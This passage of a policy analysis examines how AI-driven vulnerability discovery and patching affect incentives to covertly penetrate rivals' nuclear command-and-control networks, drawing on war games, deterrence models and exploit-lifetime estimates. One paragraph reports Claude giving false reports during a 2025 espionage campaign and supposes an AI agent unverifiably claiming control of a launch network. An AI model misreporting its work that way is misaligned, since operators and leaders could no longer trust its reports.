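The Air Force traced the fault to a circuit card, found no sign of an attack, and said that an airborne command post could still have launched the missiles. But Bruce Blair, a former launch officer and later a leading critic of American nuclear procedures, wrote in *The New York Times* in 2017 that the crews could not have told whether someone else was trying to launch the missiles, and that officials had thought hackers might have got in. He also wrote that a later search for similar weaknesses found internet connections at the silos that could have let hackers shut down the missiles' guidance systems. That claim rests on unnamed officials, but if it is right, at least part of the force was less isolated than its age suggested.

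A single faulty part left crews unable to monitor a whole squadron, because the launch centres backed each other up over shared lines. The outage didn't require an opponent to find a zero-day, and it happened in peacetime, when engineers had time to look for the cause. During a confrontation with Russia, the same fault could have looked like the start of an attack, and a Russian promise not to interfere would have helped only if American leaders believed it. Knowing that AI agents can now take over whole networks might make those leaders quicker to suspect an intruder.

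### What AI has done to old cryptography

On 6 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that AI agents working under human guidance had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old form of encryption. RSA relies on the enormous amount of computing needed to recover two large prime numbers from their product, which has more than 300 digits in a 1024-bit key. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) explains that modern systems nearly always use keys of 2048 bits or more, and that these remain secure.

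Digital signatures let a computer check that a message or software update comes from its supposed sender. Before signing, many systems fill out the message with fixed data, called padding, to make forgery harder. The researchers found that padding no longer helps if an attacker controls about half or more of the block that the device signs. The agents then repeated a laboratory forgery that another group had spent five months on.

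Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that the new forgery took the equivalent of 391 years of work by one processor core, compared with 1,380 in the earlier experiment, and finished in 3.2 days on up to 300,000 cores. Two agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code and ran 336 experiments without anyone debugging their work by hand. Most of the reduction in computing time came from better code and organisation. The researchers used a software imitation of a signing device. The attacker first has to get the device to sign about four billion chosen messages, which would take 46 days at a thousand messages a second. A guarded military device would be unlikely to allow this, and the method does not work on a device that computes the digital fingerprint of each message itself.

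The other finding is a method for breaking many keys of the same length with less computation. After one large preparatory calculation, each additional 1024-bit key would take roughly a thirtieth of the computation that earlier bulk methods required. Nobody has implemented this yet, and the figure comes from a mathematical model.

The results show that AI agents can attack the mathematics beneath old security systems as well as mistakes in their code. Cryptography in equipment that stays in service for forty years therefore has to withstand methods its designers could not foresee. However, neither these results nor any other public evidence shows that a nuclear system uses 1024-bit RSA. American standards stopped allowing new signatures with such keys long ago, though they still let systems check old ones. Many military links use ciphers in which both ends share a secret key, and neither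 finding applies to those.

American officials have begun to act on that concern. On 2 December the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and two other federal bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography in use but do not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to it. The NSA separately urged operators of classified and military networks to move faster to encryption that can resist quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency also told them to find and remove several algorithms it had never approved for national security systems. The instruction suggests that the agency does not assume its rules have kept those algorithms out.

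The replacements may not be a permanent solution. Days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical result that, in its view, lowers long-term confidence in structured lattices, a type of mathematics used in the new standards. The company said the result had no practical consequences for present systems, and the NSA left the standards unchanged. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

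### Does AI amplify old threats or create new ones?

In a 2019 chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Shahar Avin and S. M. Amadae treated AI mainly as an amplifier of existing cyber threats to nuclear systems. Much of the evidence since then fits this view. Flash drives, compromised suppliers and faulty circuit cards all caused problems before language models existed, and in the forgery experiment AI mostly made a known attack cheaper.

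The opposing view is that AI makes some attacks feasible for the first time. A state might have a stolen copy of a rival's warning software but only a few people able to read it. If a full analysis would take them thirty years, the software will be obsolete before they finish. An agent that did the same kind of analysis in a month would give the state an option it did not have before. The DeepMind work also included a new method of forging signatures on short digital fingerprints. The researchers estimate that it is about 1,600 times better than its predecessor for 1024-bit keys, but they have not run it at that size.

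Whether amplification gives an attacker a new capability depends on what was holding the attacker back. If it was a shortage of expert labour, enough AI labour removes the obstacle, and this is probably the case for much of the work on obscure code. AI helps far less if the attacker lacks a copy of the system, a person to carry code across an air gap, or a way to test an attack on a backup channel that operators rarely use. Avin and Amadae's view therefore still seems right for the final stages of an attack on NC3, but it now looks too cautious for the research that precedes one, given the results of models such as Claude Mythos Preview.

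### The case for new fail-safe reviews

A government can look for these weaknesses itself through a nuclear fail-safe review, a comprehensive, periodic examination of its nuclear weapon systems for vulnerabilities that could lead to accidental or unauthorised use. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* stresses that each state can conduct its own review without negotiation. Congress ordered a US review in 2022, and it ended in 2024 with a briefing to Congress, according to NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*. NTI has since held workshops on the idea with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan.

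The American review ended about two years before AI agents could take over a realistic company network, so any conclusions it reached about which flaws an enemy was likely to find may already be out of date. Isabelle Williams argues more broadly for new reviews in NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026). Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed, that engineers could test them adequately, and that human judgement was central to decisions. She doubts that these assumptions still hold as AI enters intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support. The people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

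Williams focuses mostly on AI that states adopt themselves, and less on AI used by intruders. The two problems overlap because each AI tool that a command centre installs adds software, another supplier and new connections to other systems, all of which an intruder could exploit. A government that mapped those connections would also learn which of its conventional networks carry nuclear traffic, which it would need to know before giving a rival a list of systems to leave alone.

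## Does AI make secret access to a rival's nuclear networks more tempting?

AI gives governments more reason to look for a way into a rival's nuclear networks because looking now takes so little effort. It does less to make that access useful in a war, and it doesn't make being discovered any less dangerous. The evidence on how strongly such access tempts governments comes mainly from Cold War history, deterrence theory and a large war game, none of which involved today's AI.

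According to the argument that AI will undermine a restraint pledge, AI makes it easier to break into a rival's nuclear networks, and secret access could provide early warning in peacetime and an advantage in war. A government can break its pledge unnoticed, and it expects its rivals to do the same. On this view, each government therefore keeps its access as a hedge, whatever it has promised.

A government gains from breaking into a rival's nuclear networks if *V* > *C* + *dL*, where *V* is the value of the access, *C* the cost of getting and keeping it, *d* the chance that the rival discovers it, and *L* the loss if that happens. AI reduces *C*. But if *V* is 100, *d* is 10% and *L* is 1,000, cutting *C* from 20 to 5 lowers *C* + *dL* only from 120 to 105, and the government should still stay out. Reducing *C* changes the decision only if it was already close, or if AI also changes another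 term.

### Cheaper searches

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) puts the cost of Stuxnet at hundreds of millions of dollars and several years of work, but that also covers intelligence, testing and delivery, which AI has not made nearly as cheap.

Lindsay (2019) later wrote that the difficulties of gaining remote access to NC3 and covert control over it "cannot be overstated". Current models did not exist then, but the public evidence of AI progress is still much stronger for finding flaws than for keeping hidden control of a network. Small Wars Journal's *Claude Mythos Preview and the Erosion of Cyber Defense* (2026), a commentary on conventional military networks, argues instead that AI will give attackers continuous access, because defenders have to test and install each repair without interrupting operations. It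 gives no example of a model keeping such access, and evasion barely improved in Irregular's tests. AI-assisted repair may also shorten the time each exploit works.

Money was probably never the main obstacle for the richest states. A government that believes access to a rival's NC3 could save one of its cities would pay far more than Stuxnet cost. AI may matter more to nuclear powers with fewer skilled people. Gartzke and Lindsay suggested in 2016 that Indian and Pakistani NC3 might have weaknesses worth exploiting, but that each country might lack the skill to exploit the other's. AI could supply some of that skill, and a pledge among the United States, Russia and China would not cover either country.

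### What a foothold is worth

An intelligence agency benefits from a foothold in a rival's nuclear networks every day that it can read something useful there, but the wartime benefit is much less certain. In *A cyber SIOP?*, Long (2017) expects cyber operations against nuclear forces to have only temporary effects and thinks leaders would be unlikely to rely on them alone. The operation would have to delay a launch long enough for missiles or aircraft to destroy the weapons.

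That might seem feasible against a small arsenal. Long quotes John Harvey, a former senior Pentagon official, who proposed disrupting the arming and firing systems of North Korean warheads or slipping flaws into their designs. Harvey thought this was technically possible with "a bit of luck here and there". A government facing hundreds of Russian or Chinese warheads would need much more luck, because even a few surviving missiles could destroy several cities.

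The attacker also cannot rehearse properly. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that a weapon kept completely secret tends to perform badly because its owners never practise with it in realistic conditions. The only fully realistic test of a foothold in NC3 is to disrupt the rival's working network, which could reveal the foothold. Operators can practise on a replica, and AI might help them build a better one, but it would lack any backup line their intelligence had missed.

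The temptation also depends on how the rival has built its network. Schneider argues that highly centralised command or data-processing hubs can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. An attacker who can disable one hub is much more likely to succeed than one who must block five separate routes. AI therefore adds most to the wartime value of access when a rival has few backup routes, and mainly to its intelligence value when the rival has many.

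### Canopy Wing

The United States may have pursued this kind of advantage long before AI. According to East German intelligence sources, in the early 1980s it developed an electronic warfare programme called Canopy Wing to interfere with Soviet military command, including command of nuclear forces. Gartzke and Lindsay describe documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained, allegedly from a source in NATO. The methods in the documents included short-circuiting equipment with microscopic carbon fibres, jamming communications just before an attack so that the Soviet Union could not strike back, and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines.

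The documents also covered destroying command bunkers with precision weapons. Gartzke and Lindsay infer that the jamming was meant to support a first strike, because on its own it would have achieved little. Soviet commanders would have restored their communications, concluded that an attack was coming and repaired the weaknesses. The Americans could have used the capability only once, and would have had a strong reason to use it as part of an all-out attack.

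*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) treats Canopy Wing as a clear case for concealment, because the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. It may have done so for its nuclear forces in the mid-1980s. The case suggests that a nuclear power will invest in disabling a rival's command system despite the danger, and that secrecy may not last. But the public account depends on what a hostile intelligence service said it had obtained, and a list of methods in a planning document does not show that any of them worked.

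### Why a secret is hard to trade away

Arms control usually limits weapons that both sides can count. The Soviet Union could parade missiles through Red Square because knowing about a missile does little to help anyone stop it. An exploit, by contrast, loses most of its value once the victim understands it.

Suppose American negotiators told China they could cut the link between Beijing and a missile base, and offered to give up this access in return for a concession. China would ask for proof. If the Americans explained the flaw, Chinese engineers would repair it, and the Americans would have nothing left to trade. If they refused to explain, China could not tell whether they were bluffing. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem.

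The same secrecy can make a crisis harder to settle. An attacker who has quietly disabled a rival's launch system sees no need to back down, and the rival stands firm because it still believes its weapons will work. Gartzke and Lindsay consider undetected compromise the outcome most likely to lead to war. If the rival finds the intrusion but cannot remove it, it may make concessions or feel pressure to launch while it can. If the rival removes the intruder, it restores the balance of power but has learned something alarming about the attacker's intentions. These outcomes follow from a theoretical model and have no known historical examples.

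Governments sometimes reveal secret capabilities. Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that governments are more likely to do so when they could duplicate the capability and the rival may struggle to counter it. In the 1960s the United States was good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret because it feared the Soviet navy would make the submarines quieter. According to their 2017 essay, a spy ring gave the secret away, and the United States took years to recover even part of its advantage.

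AI could make some undisclosed flaws less valuable. A government that can find another flaw in a week loses little by disclosing one, so it might disclose a few as a sign of good faith. But when the target is an isolated network, finding a way in is often harder than finding a flaw. If the intruder's access depends on one maintenance company, finding another route might take years.

Green and Long note that very few American officials have a full view of secret programmes across the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Diplomats negotiating a no-entry pledge might therefore not know which operations their own side would have to stop.

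### What discovery would cost

Secrecy encourages cheating only if a government expects to keep the secret or does not much mind being found out. Joshua Rovner and Tyler Moore argued that states that use cyber capabilities openly suffer little blowback. Buchanan (2017) disputed this in *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine*. Levite and colleagues suggest that a response may be mild partly because leaders face no public pressure to retaliate for an intrusion the public never hears about. But experience with ordinary espionage is a poor guide to how a government would react to finding an intruder in its launch system.

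Soviet behaviour in the 1980s shows how seriously a nuclear power can take the fear of a surprise attack. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* describes Project RYaN, a system the Soviet KGB and East German intelligence worked on between 1981 and 1989 to detect preparations for a Western nuclear first strike. Long recounts a 1984 Soviet exercise in which American bombers took advantage of electronic warfare to hit command centres just before a devastating attack on Soviet nuclear forces. Evidence of a programme like Canopy Wing would have fitted that scenario closely.

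Fear does not necessarily bring a state close to war. In *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, Miles challenges the common view that Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983, nearly provoked a Soviet first strike. Even if he is right, a government frightened by an intrusion might keep its forces on higher alert for years, which would raise the risk of an accident.

Easier searches for vulnerabilities could also make a rival more likely to discover an intrusion. A government limited to one foothold will guard it carefully, but if it can open ten, it may be tempted to do so. If each has an independent 10% chance of discovery in a year, the chance that the rival finds at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. AI would then lower *C* in the inequality but raise *d*. After finding one intruder, a government may also mistake the next ordinary fault for another intrusion, an error that Long considers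 easy to make in a crisis.

### The cybersecurity dilemma

Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016) explains how two states could frighten each other even if neither planned to attack. He adapts an idea from international relations, the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. A government that wants warning of an attack breaks into its rival's networks, and it has to start well before any crisis because intrusions take a long time to prepare. The rival finds the intruder, assumes the worst about its purpose, and breaks into the first state's networks in return.

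Nuclear forces of unequal size make this worse. According to Levite and colleagues, China's main fear is that the United States wants to be able to strike first and blunt any retaliation. American strategists worry that China is building up its forces to stop the United States from defending its allies. If American spies entered a Chinese command network to check whether a nuclear alert was defensive, Chinese officials might mistake this for the first stage of the disarming attack they already feared. China might then break into American networks to look for signs of that attack, which would confirm the Americans' fears.

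AI can strengthen these suspicions even if neither side uses it against the other's NC3. Each government knows that searching for flaws now takes less effort and that its rival also has capable models, so it may assume the rival is already searching.

But suspecting a rival of breaking the pledge is a weaker reason to keep secret access to its NC3 than it looks, because a foothold in China's NC3 does nothing to keep Chinese intruders out of American NC3. A government that wants to protect itself would usually do better to secure its own systems. It could also spy on the rival's cyber units to learn which networks they had entered, which would not break a pledge that covers only NC3. A foothold in the rival's command system makes more sense for a government that wants intelligence about nuclear forces, the ability to retaliate in kind, or a way to limit damage in a nuclear war. Those aims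 would exist even if the government trusted its rival to keep the pledge.

### A war game with 580 players

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, studied what people do once they have this kind of access. They ran games with 580 players in 115 teams at American universities and military institutions, in Norway, Argentina and Thailand, and online. About 71% of the players were American, and 56% had at least fifteen years of professional experience. About 15% described themselves as cyber experts and 16% as nuclear experts.

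Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and declared the region its own. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. Most teams played both crises and wrote a response plan for each.

The organisers randomly assigned each team one of four situations. Some teams had an exploit that would probably cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons, though nobody knew for how long. Others learned that the neighbour had the same kind of exploit against them (a "vulnerability" in the study's terms). A third group had both, and a fourth had neither.

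| What the team had | Used an NC3 exploit, first crisis | Used an NC3 exploit, second crisis | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Nuclear weapons used, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45% | 82% | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | About half the exploit-only rate | 92% | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | None supplied | None supplied | 28% | None |
| Neither | None supplied | None supplied | 28% | None |

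Having an exploit was more dangerous than facing one. No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and only teams with an exploit used them in the second. Many players saw the exploit as less escalatory because it was covert and the neighbour might not be able to trace it. Others saw it as a way to enable air strikes or special operations against the neighbour's nuclear forces. In the second crisis, 43 teams described plans to attack those forces, and 39 of the plans included a cyberattack on NC3. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans.

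Knowing about a vulnerability mostly made players cautious about nuclear weapons. Among those whose team had a vulnerability but no exploit, 60% said in the first crisis that this encouraged nuclear restraint, and 48% said so in the second. But some teams took dangerous precautions by automating nuclear retaliation or giving launch authority to lower commanders. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons against a successful attack on NC3, even if no nuclear attack had occurred.

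The teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability most closely resemble two rivals who can each break into the other's networks. Their own vulnerability seemed to discourage them from using the exploit in the first crisis, but nearly all of them used it in the second. One team assumed that the neighbour had already compromised its NC3, so it attacked the neighbour's NC3 to buy time. Mutual vulnerability therefore did little to restrain players in the crisis where restraint mattered most, which is a bad sign for a pledge that depends on fear of retaliation in kind.

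The game has several limits. Schneider and colleagues deliberately gave teams an extreme exploit, and consider such an exploit unlikely to exist unless a state has a highly centralised NC3 with few backups. The teams faced no live opponent, so nobody retaliated. Nuclear use occurred in 9% of the second-crisis games, or about ten teams, and the gap between 21% and 11% may reflect the choices of a handful of those teams. The teams were also given access, so none had to decide in peacetime whether to break in, and none had signed a pledge. The results are therefore better evidence about the temptation to use existing access than about the temptation to acquire it.

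The game also did not test AI, since no team's situation depended on how anyone had found the exploit. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* experiment did vary how far a rival great power had adopted AI. It ran crisis games in early 2023 with players who all had at least ten years of national security experience, and the rival's level of AI adoption had no observable effect on their strategy. But the experiment concerned AI across the rival's whole security system and took place before AI models could take over a network.

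AI could still worsen the overconfidence that Schneider and colleagues observed. They described the exploit and the vulnerability to players in almost the same uncertain terms, yet players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the human operators could catch Claude's false reports by trying the passwords it supplied. An agency could not so easily check an AI agent's report that it controlled a launch network, and might pass the claim on to leaders who wanted to believe it.

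### What governments do with the flaws they find

A government that discovers a flaw in commercial software can tell the maker or keep the flaw secret for spying and attack. The United States decides through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw that isn't publicly known submits it to a board of officials from the intelligence agencies, the military, law enforcement and civilian departments. They weigh how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and how useful it would be for intelligence. The charter favours disclosure unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy, and each year the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret. Agreements with foreign partners or private sellers can limit what the government discloses.

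The journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2025 that the government had disclosed 39 flaws through this process in 2023, including ten that the board had first considered in earlier years. The official document she obtained did not include the number of flaws kept secret.

Keeping a software flaw secret can cause harm. The National Security Agency used one in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, according to *The Washington Post*, before hackers stole the exploit and published it in 2017. North Korean hackers then built it into WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals.

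AI increases the risk of keeping flaws in common software secret, because a rival with a similar model may find the same ones. That should favour disclosure. But this reasoning hardly applies to a program that only Russian warning stations use, because leaving a flaw in it open exposes no American company or hospital. Washington would also be unlikely to report the flaw to the Russian maker. The US process for deciding whether to disclose flaws therefore does least to limit the retention of flaws in the specialised software that matters most to NC3.

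Chinese law gives the state early knowledge of flaws in network products. Since September 2021, companies that provide these products in China have had to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rule also restricts publishing flaws before a fix is ready and bars people from sharing details with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso of the Atlantic Council found in *Sleight of Hand* (2023) that these reports reach bodies linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

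Microsoft said in 2022 that China-based groups were using more zero-days, probably because of the rule, then in its first full year. The timing fits, though better detection could also explain part of the increase. As companies use AI to search their own products, the rule will require them to report many more flaws to the ministry, some before customers have a fix.

A state that can reliably use AI to write exploits during an intrusion has less need to stockpile flaws. The group behind the 2025 campaign had Claude write exploits as it went.

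None of the three pledges described earlier would require a government to disclose a flaw or stop looking for one. A state could withdraw from every NC3 network and honor its pledge for years while keeping exploits for the software those networks run. If it later changed its mind, it would still have to get its code into the networks. AI could help it regain access faster to systems it could reach through a supplier or a shared satellite terminal.

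## Does AI-assisted repair make secret access less worth having?

An exploit works only until someone repairs the flaw behind it, and defenders can search for flaws with the same AI models that attackers use. If defenders find and close most flaws first, secret access to a rival's NC3 loses much of its value, and a government gives up less by promising to stay out. This argument is fairly strong for single exploits in software that defenders can update quickly, but weaker for NC3, where repairs are probably slow and an intruder may already be inside. Faster repair could even lead a government to break in earlier and in more places.

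### When more searching starts to favour the defender

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe set out the theory behind the argument in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). In their model of software flaws, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. While both sides search only a little, extra searching helps the attacker because the defender has probably not found the same flaws. Once both search very thoroughly, the defender has found nearly everything the attacker could find.

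A simplified version gives the same pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *q*, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds before the attacker can use it. The attacker can then expect 100 × *q*(1 − *q*) usable flaws, which is about 5 when *q* is 5%, 25 when *q* is 50%, 5 again when *q* is 95%, and only 1 when *q* is 99%. If the two sides use similar models and tend to find the same flaws, the attacker can expect fewer.

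The later phase, which favours the defender, occurs only if the defender repairs enough of the flaws it finds. If it repairs a fraction *r* of them, the attacker can expect to have 100 × *q*(1 − *rq*) unrepaired flaws. When *r* is one half, this number keeps rising as both sides' searches improve, reaching 50 when they find everything, so the later phase never begins.

Quick and complete repair is the model's least realistic assumption for NC3. The model also treats flaws as the only way in, but an intruder might use a stolen password or a compromised supplier. And it starts with a fixed set of flaws, while modernisation keeps adding new code.

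One of the assumptions is wrong in a way that helps the defender. A government has the source code of its own warning software and a working copy to test, while its rival may have neither. If the defender finds 95% of the flaws and the attacker finds 5%, the attacker can expect to have 0.25 usable flaws instead of 5.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and considered how AI would change each. He found no single answer. He lists the defender's need for reliability and heavier bureaucracy among the attacker's advantages, and both apply strongly to nuclear forces. Defenders have the advantage of designing the network and being able to watch what happens inside it.

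### What automated repair has achieved

The August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, provides a baseline for AI-assisted repair. Seven teams built systems to find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software, and the systems searched 54 million lines of code. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. The average patch took 45 minutes.

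The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They produced patches for 11, all in Java programs, but none for the six flaws in programs written in C, a language common in operating systems and electronic equipment.

DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task, but a task was less than a complete repair. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts proving that a flaw exists, patching it and assessing a bug report as separate successes. The teams spent about $359,000 on computing in total, or roughly $6,600 for each of the 54 planted and real flaws they patched. The cost per flaw was this high partly because seven teams were hunting for the same flaws.

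The systems repaired 80% of the planted flaws they found. With *r* at 80% in the formula above, 20 of 100 flaws would remain open to an attacker if both sides found them all. That is much better for the defender than a 50% repair rate, but it is enough for an intruder who needs only one way in.

Newer evidence is clearer about finding flaws than about repairing them. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the DARPA finalists had found another 83 flaws in real software by March 2026. When Anthropic announced the flaws Mythos Preview had found, in April, maintainers had barely begun to repair them. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Justin Cappos, a security professor at New York University, said in November that AI was still not quite as good at patching bugs as at exploiting them.

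People are often the bottleneck in repairing software. PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, relies on a small group of volunteers and contractors for its security. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that a team member reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before the team reaches a verdict. *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (Barron, 2026) describes an influx of reports brought by AI tools. Many concern faults that are worth fixing but do not count as vulnerabilities. A nuclear power could afford a larger team, but it would have to recruit people with security clearances who understand unusual systems, and it could not ask the public for help.

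### How long an exploit lasts

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by the research organisation RAND, estimated how long exploits lasted in the years before AI could find flaws in bulk. Its data covered 2002 to 2016 and came from a group that developed exploits, some of whose researchers had worked for governments. The average exploit and its underlying flaw lasted 6.9 years before becoming public, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

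In a simple model, a government loses exploits at a constant yearly rate, λ. The chance that an exploit still works after *t* years is then S(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*), and its average life is 1/λ. An average of 6.9 years gives a λ of 0.145. The formula predicts that a quarter of exploits will last less than 2.0 years and a quarter more than 9.6, fairly close to what RAND found.

Nobody has published a comparable estimate for the current generation of AI. The right-hand column below assumes that AI-assisted defence raises λ tenfold.

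| | λ = 0.145 (RAND's historical estimate) | λ = 1.45 (assumed tenfold rise) |
|---|---|---|
| Average life of an exploit | 6.9 years | About 8 months |
| Chance that one exploit still works after a year | 86.5% | 23.5% |
| Independent exploits needed for 95% confidence that at least one works after a year | 2 | 12 |
| Chance of losing a given exploit during a 30-day crisis | 1.2% | 11.2% |

At the higher rate, a single exploit is worth much less, because a government that acquired one this year could not sensibly rely on it in next year's war plan. The government would therefore lose less by giving the exploit up.

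The same change makes dependable access harder to keep. A government can store twelve exploits at home without breaking into anything, but to attack an isolated network it may have to plant its code in advance, so twelve exploits could mean twelve intrusions. If each intrusion carries the 10% yearly risk of discovery assumed earlier, the chance that the rival finds at least one within a year rises from 19% with two intrusions to 72% with twelve.

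A government that can replace lost exploits quickly needs to hold fewer at a time. Even at the higher rate, two working exploits give a 98.7% chance that at least one still works a month later. A government that topped up its stock every month would need about three new exploits a year. AI might make finding them easy for common commercial software, but not for a system that an intruder can reach only through one maintenance company.

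Waiting also becomes riskier. A government with one exploit has an 11.2% chance of losing it during a month-long crisis, and its commanders may argue for using it while it still works. With two independent exploits, the chance of losing both is about 1.3%. The government with the least access therefore faces the most pressure to act early. A second exploit adds little protection, though, if one software update can fix both flaws.

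In practice λ would not stay constant. A flaw that has survived several AI searches is probably one that current models cannot find, so it may survive the next search too. When a much better model is released, defenders may find many old flaws within a few weeks, and a government that relies on secret access could lose most of its stock at once.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND's collection of exploits was small and possibly unusual, and that it shows when flaws became public, not when a rival secretly found them. Most of the exploits were for widely used products such as Microsoft's, which thousands of outside researchers examine. Few people outside a government can examine its nuclear software, so flaws there may last longer unless the government searches for them itself.

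### The PHP emergency

In 2024, researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP, but nobody could exploit them, so the developers left them alone. In 2026, the security company Calif developed working exploits with the help of AI (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). The two flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, had been in the language for more than a decade. *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (PHP Foundation, 2026) explains one of them. If a request hit PHP's memory limit at exactly the wrong moment, the software could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. With the right timing, an attacker could run code on the server without logging in.

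The repair took months. Decisions by consensus and a shortage of specialists delayed work on one of the flaws, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026). The developers planned to give large web hosts the fix before announcing it, but released the patches early, on 21 October, after the flaws' identifiers leaked. Four days earlier, Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell. Kelly (2026) reported in *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* that security agencies told operators to patch immediately or take their systems offline. Many operators first had to find out whether they ran PHP at all, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

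The feared wave of mass break-ins had not come by the end of October. Whittaker credited the advance work with the web hosts and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws. He thought the secrecy arrangement had largely held, while TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) describes it as broken. Some websites had shut down as a precaution, and specialists were still debating in December whether the response had been excessive. The lack of mass break-ins is only mildly reassuring for NC3, because an intelligence service would use such a flaw quietly against a few chosen targets.

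PHP users who had installed the October update were still exposed. Another critical flaw became public on 23 October and was not fixed until 19 November. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that the release that day fixed seven critical flaws, one of which existed because an October patch for PHP2Shell had been incomplete.

A fast repair can also come too late. In April 2026 the makers of cPanel, a program for managing web servers, released a patch about 28 hours after confirming a serious flaw. According to Patch Day Alert, attackers had already been exploiting the flaw for about two months.

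Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. When WordPress, a popular system for building websites, released an emergency fix in July 2026, attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). Google reported in November that hackers were using language models to analyze patches this way.

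AI-assisted repair of commercial software protects everyone who updates promptly, but it could make networks that update slowly, including some nuclear systems, less secure for a time. Suppose a nuclear command post uses a commercial database and takes six months to approve an update. When the database company publishes a repair, foreign intelligence services can learn about the flaw the same day and then have six months to use it.

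### The NSA's three-day outage

On 17 November an internal network that the NSA uses for classified communications began to fail, and the disruption lasted three days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the patching that followed the PHP alert. In an interview quoted in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026), he said some systems did "not come back up" as expected after their updates. The NSA described the work only as "scheduled routine maintenance", which is compatible with Clayton's account. A source told Matishak that the agency's classified national security work continued throughout.

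It was mainly members of Congress who described the patching as hurried. *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner on the pressure to patch many vulnerabilities "immediately, often all at once". Clayton said that the rate of patching was increasing because of advances in computing, but did not specifically blame AI. Matishak reported that it was unclear whether AI had helped to find the flaw that the NSA was repairing. Officials saw no evidence of an attack.

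Other organisations had outages that month, but their link to AI is weaker. Microsoft traced its own partly to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, and said AI was not the cause.

Although the NSA's network is not NC3, the comparison is informative because a well-funded agency that specialises in computer security lost normal use of a classified network for days, apparently through its own repairs. The risk grows with the number of updates. If each update has an independent 1% chance of causing an outage, ten updates a year give about a 10% chance of at least one outage, and a hundred give about 63%.

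An outage of that length in a launch network would do some of the damage a no-disruption pledge is meant to prevent, even with no rival involved. As with the missile outage in Wyoming, officials in a crisis might also suspect an intruder, even if they knew they had just installed an update.

### Why nuclear networks would get repairs later

Governments do not publish how long they take to repair flaws in NC3, but several features of these systems suggest that repairs are slow. Suppose an AI search finds a flaw in a program that relays launch orders. Engineers have to find out which systems use the program, then write a repair or request one from a supplier that may have gone out of business years ago.

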